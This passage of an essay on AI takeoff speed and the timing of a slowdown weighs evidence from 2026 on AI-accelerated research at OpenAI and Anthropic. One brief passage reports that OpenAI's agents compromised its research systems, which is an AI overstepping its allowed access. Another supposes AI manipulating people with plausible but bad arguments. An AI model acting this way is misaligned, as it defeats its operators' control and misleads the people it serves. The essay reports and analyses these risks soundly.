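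A longer window could also end in a sudden jump. In Cotra's unlucky case, where AI is good only at AI research, it might spend months searching almost blindly for better designs and then find one that takes off very quickly.

Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence probably has thresholds. They say the change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual but still far too quick for other animals to adapt to. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might find better algorithms and chip designs, and before long there could be a thousand AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people. They think AI could become much more efficient, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* (If Anyone Builds It), they add that AI may lack only one "missing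 piece". They conclude that people must act soon because the critical moment might come quickly, although their main argument, that superintelligence would kill everyone, doesn't depend on a fast takeoff.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes 2025) describes the most extreme version, in which a small team using very little computing power takes its system from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes doesn't expect today's language models to reach superintelligence, but thinks a different, much more powerful kind of algorithm could. He concedes that sudden, long-overdue breakthroughs are rare in very profitable technologies, but gives a few examples of inventions that could have come years earlier, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. A critic who replied to him expected the transition to take six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

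If Byrnes is right, slowing late is close to hopeless, because there would be no warning from the leading companies' models, and inspectors watching large data centres might miss the project. An early pause on large training runs wouldn't help much either, because it would target the wrong kind of AI. Limits on chips might help a little more, because the less computing power there is when someone finds the new algorithm, the fewer copies of the system its owners can run.

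The length of crunch time depends partly on how quickly physical production can be automated. Cotra, crediting Davidson, points out that automating AI research automates only part of the process of making more AI. AI systems also need chips, which require factories, machines and raw materials. She thinks superhuman AI could take over that work too, perhaps within a year or a couple of years. If a shortage of chips soon limits the gains from better software, people might gain time at that stage. Otherwise, AI could be far beyond human ability before it has built any factories.

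Other work besides alignment also has to be done during crunch time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges such as new weapons, the seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, and the rights of digital beings. If a year is just long enough for alignment, it may be too short to address these challenges too.

### The case for gradual progress

Belrose thinks slow takeoff is the default because each further improvement in a model's abilities takes much more computing power than the last. Some researchers had reported abilities that appeared suddenly as models grew, but she cites a later analysis that found these abilities improve smoothly when measured in a suitable way. In a slow takeoff, each system is only a little stronger than the one before, and developers can use the models they have already tested to help align the next.

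*Against “argument from overhang risk”* takes nearly the opposite view of intelligence, arguing that even within the human range, small differences lead to wildly different results. The two claims are compatible, because test scores could rise smoothly with computing power while the effects on the world came suddenly, for example when AI became just good enough to do research without human help. Smooth curves are therefore weaker evidence for a long window than they appear.

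Limits on spending may also slow AI progress. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading developers will have little computing power left to take over from other users. For them to keep growing fourfold a year after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. If it doesn't, progress in the last stretch before crunch time could be slower than in recent years.

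Many economists expect AI to change the economy slowly. As Cotra describes their view, rich economies have grown by about 2 per cent a year for more than a century, even as electricity, television and computers spread, and AI will not change that rate. People who expect a fast takeoff look further back, to a time when growth was perhaps 0.1 per cent a year, and see a long acceleration that AI could continue. Cotra finds the second view more convincing, but says each side has a ready explanation of the other's mistake, so argument rarely changes anyone's mind.

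The chance that crunch time will be very short lowers the value of waiting, but it may not be enough by itself to make an early pause the better choice. Suppose Davidson's tenfold multiplier applies only if the window is long enough to use, and a saved month is otherwise worth nothing. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the window lasts only days, a month saved for crunch time is still worth seven early months on average. With a multiplier of two, it would be worth only 1.4.

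## How would anyone know that crunch time had begun, and what has to be done before it?

Anyone who wants to slow AI late needs a way to tell when that time has come. When Stein-Perlman published his scenarios in 2023, he wrote that crunch time had not begun and that he expected to predict it "decently well" about a year ahead by noticing AI systems with nearly dangerous abilities. One reader asked for criteria that AI had not yet met but would very likely meet before it became dangerous. Another said crunch time had already begun, "doubly so" since GPT-4, and asked which predictors were still missing. The reply was that the term has many meanings and here mostly meant a time shortly before critical systems when alignment research is much more productive, but the exchange produced no list of criteria.

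Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that no agreed signal would ever come that AGI was near. When a fire alarm rings, everyone in the room knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky cited a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Most people who were alone reported it, but most groups of three did not, because each person saw the others staying calm. He also pointed out that even the people doing the work can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew.

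### What the 2026 measures show

There were plenty of signs in 2026 that crunch time might have begun. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. But people still set the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

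OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents finished without help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Researchers probably hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, so the figures may understate progress. But the figures also leave out most of the work researchers still keep for themselves, such as deciding what to work on.

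*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of that judgement, the choice of experiments. AI models designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research problems, while the same coding agent ran every experiment so that coding skill would not affect the result. A model that matches an expert's score with half the computing power counts as having twice the expert's "experimental taste". On this measure, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times the best human attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Leading models' experimental taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores show no such acceleration, doubling about every 14.6 months. Whether the experiment shows a sharp speed-up in progress therefore depends on which measure is used.

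In TasteVal the model doesn't choose its own problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that choice, by comparing more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers that human researchers later wrote in four fields. The agents fell well short, mainly because they were poor at turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. But the test partly measures resemblance to human work as well as quality, so a brilliant proposal that no human had thought of would count as a miss.

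The broader measures also conflict. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, cite a simple forecast from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI automates more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. The forecast extends existing trends, so it can't show whether a faster trend has begun. They also note that Epoch AI's independent index of AI capabilities showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

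In November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities there are probably advancing about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

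These findings conflict less than they seem to. METR's main estimate covers a single company and includes later data. Fist and Khan point out that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, so any index of public models lags behind the best models in use.

A doubling may also mean that AI is doing far more of the work than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that AI progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

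speed of research ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With computing power fixed, doubling the speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve.

Such self-reports deserve some suspicion. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that AI had slowed down software developers in a controlled trial run by METR, though she didn't expect that to last.

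*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with what AI does inside companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths that people extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents manage on real work, and 41 times as long as those Google's agents manage. This gap is a serious objection to forecasts that rely on benchmarks. It also somewhat weakens METR's finding, because METR's main published measure is also a benchmark index and METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

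### Has crunch time arrived?

Some people think crunch time has already begun. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, places the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of AI improving itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Whether they are right depends on what "crunch time" means.

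| Crunch time begins when | Evidence in late 2026 | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic | Probably, at one company |
| AI does almost all AI research | Agents finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, and people set priorities | No |
| AI makes alignment research much more productive | Strong results on one measurable problem, weak results on judging proposals | Unclear |
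| Critical systems are close | Forecasts of fully automated AI research range from 2027 to 2032 | Nobody knows |

There is little evidence on how much AI can help with alignment research. Fist and Khan describe a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, against 23 per cent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. But in August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which models picked the better of two safety research proposals. Its Fable 5 model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Other human researchers agree with them about 77 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. AI seems to help a great deal with improving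 a score on a problem someone has already chosen, but much less with choosing the problem.

If crunch time means the last stretch before critical systems, people may be able to tell only afterwards when it began. The other definitions at least let people decide when to act. Someone who wants to slow AI once it greatly speeds up AI research now has little reason to wait. Waiting until AI does almost all the research will give a clearer signal but leave much less time to respond.

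### Evidence that stays inside companies

The companies automating AI research have the best evidence about it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when it sees, or expects to see, capabilities advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version expressed less confidence and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe,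 but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public learned this on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date of the models in question. METR had unusually good access, so outsiders without it would probably take longer. Outsiders still can't check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but the strongest evidence of acceleration will often be a description of what makes research faster, which a company worried about a race should not publish. Cotra reads the public evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic wrote in documents for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

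### How a year can shrink to nothing

Suppose crunch time lasts W months. People notice it D months after it begins, and then need A months to agree on a slowdown and enforce it. The usable time is

U = W − D − A.

Suppose W is 12 months, Cotra's guess for how long the transition to vastly superhuman AI would last by default, and D is four months, roughly the delay in the Anthropic case. Plan A allows about six months for inspectors to set up their equipment, and a US-China deal within two months would be very quick, so A is eight months. Subtracting D and A from W leaves no time.

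| | Window | Delay in noticing | Time to agree and enforce | Usable time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Faster reporting by companies | 12 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Faster reporting, with inspections ready | 12 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

All figures are illustrative and in months. If a slowdown then makes the remaining time ten times longer, as Cotra would like, each month that preparation saves becomes ten months.

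A single company can act much faster than two governments. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training once it discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems. But OpenAI also found that when it restricts one model, work easily shifts to others. In the week after it tightened security for its Astra model in August, the computing power used for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59 per cent, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.

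If governments got the year's warning that Stein-Perlman hopes for, D would be minus 12, they could finish their eight months of preparation before the window opened, and all 12 months would be usable. The experience of 2026 offers little support for that hope, since well-informed people can't agree on whether the window is already open. Governments could act on weaker signs, but they would then have more false alarms, which would raise Bostrom's worry about pauses that seem pointless.

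### Work that can't wait

Even a usable window of nine months is too short for some kinds of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that direct work on a danger tends to be more useful when the danger is near, because people see distant problems less clearly and may work on the wrong ones. But he argued that it is better to set a field's direction early, before people have put work into a mistaken one. Early effort also achieves more when it compounds, as when people improve their skills or recruit others who will recruit more.

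Training researchers is the clearest example of work that has to be done before crunch time. Stein-Perlman listed a larger safety field among the advantages of crunch time, but the field will be larger only if people have joined and learned the work by then. AI labour doesn't remove the need for trained researchers. One commenter on his scenarios doubted that AI could ever help with the harder parts of alignment, arguing that people who lack the expertise can't safely delegate to assistants that may be incompetent or ill-intentioned.

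Research that people have to do in sequence is another. Six three-month experiments, each designed from the results of the last, take eighteen months however many researchers are available. Extra labour also helps less when experiments need a lot of computing power. If Cotra's square-root formula holds for safety research, ten times the labour would make it only about 3.2 times as fast. The tenfold gain that Davidson suggested would take a hundred times the labour, or more computing power for safety teams.

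Physical goods also take time to make. Fist and Khan worry that defenders may not be able to develop or deploy strong protective equipment in time to stop an attack with an engineered virus. AI might design a better mask in an afternoon, but until it can also speed up factories, a country that wants hundreds of millions of masks has to order them in advance.

In the calculation above, six of the 12 months go to building the means to verify a pause. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want governments to support this work. Fist and Khan want the US to start now on verification technology, on more transparency about automated AI research, and on having officials who can understand what companies report. They argue that such steps do little harm if the risks turn out to be small. A reader of *Slowing AI* also suggested working out early how people could hold crunch time in a stable state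 for a very long time.

### When AI is good at the wrong things

Early work would matter even more if AI's skills develop unevenly. In the discussion where Davidson gave his tenfold figure, another participant argued that AI may be especially bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, because training needs large amounts of data or quick, easy feedback, and these fields have neither. AI would then speed up coding, technology and the manipulation of people much more than the thinking needed to steer these developments. It could even hold back that thinking by producing plausible but bad arguments faster than people can find the flaws in them.

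Davidson expected philosophy to speed up less than mathematics and coding, but more than experimental science because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. He conceded that none of this helps if AI can't do philosophy properly, though he thought AI systems had been fairly good at it so far. The results from 2026 give the pessimist some support, since AI already beats experts at choosing AI experiments but struggles to judge safety proposals. These results point towards Cotra's worst case, an AI skilled only at AI research, but fall well short of it.

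Belrose gave the main argument against relying on early work. Before GPT-3 in 2020, she wrote, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they did mostly theory, which achieved very little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leader in that work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. She expected a pause to bring another such "winter". One critic answered that if alignment is as hard as the institute believed, its approach was never likely to succeed, so its failure doesn't show that newer approaches are any better. Her argument is also weaker now, because researchers who paused today would still have models far stronger than GPT-3 to experiment on. It also gives no reason to delay training people or building inspection equipment, since the work that failed was theory about systems that didn't yet exist.

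Cotra, whose plan relies on AI labour more than most, thinks nobody should wait for crunch time to start work. But starting early doesn't require slowing AI early, since governments can stockpile masks and train inspectors while companies develop AI at full speed. The need for early work supports an early slowdown only if the preparations will take longer than the time left.

Suppose it takes five years to turn a student into an independent alignment researcher, and crunch time begins when AI does almost all AI research. A student who starts today will be ready if that happens in 2032, as METR forecasts, but will need three more years if it happens at the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median estimate. A slowdown could provide those years, but it could use up some or all of the lead over competitors. Safety teams could also make up part of the shortfall by hiring experienced researchers away from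 capabilities work, which takes months and doesn't require a slowdown.
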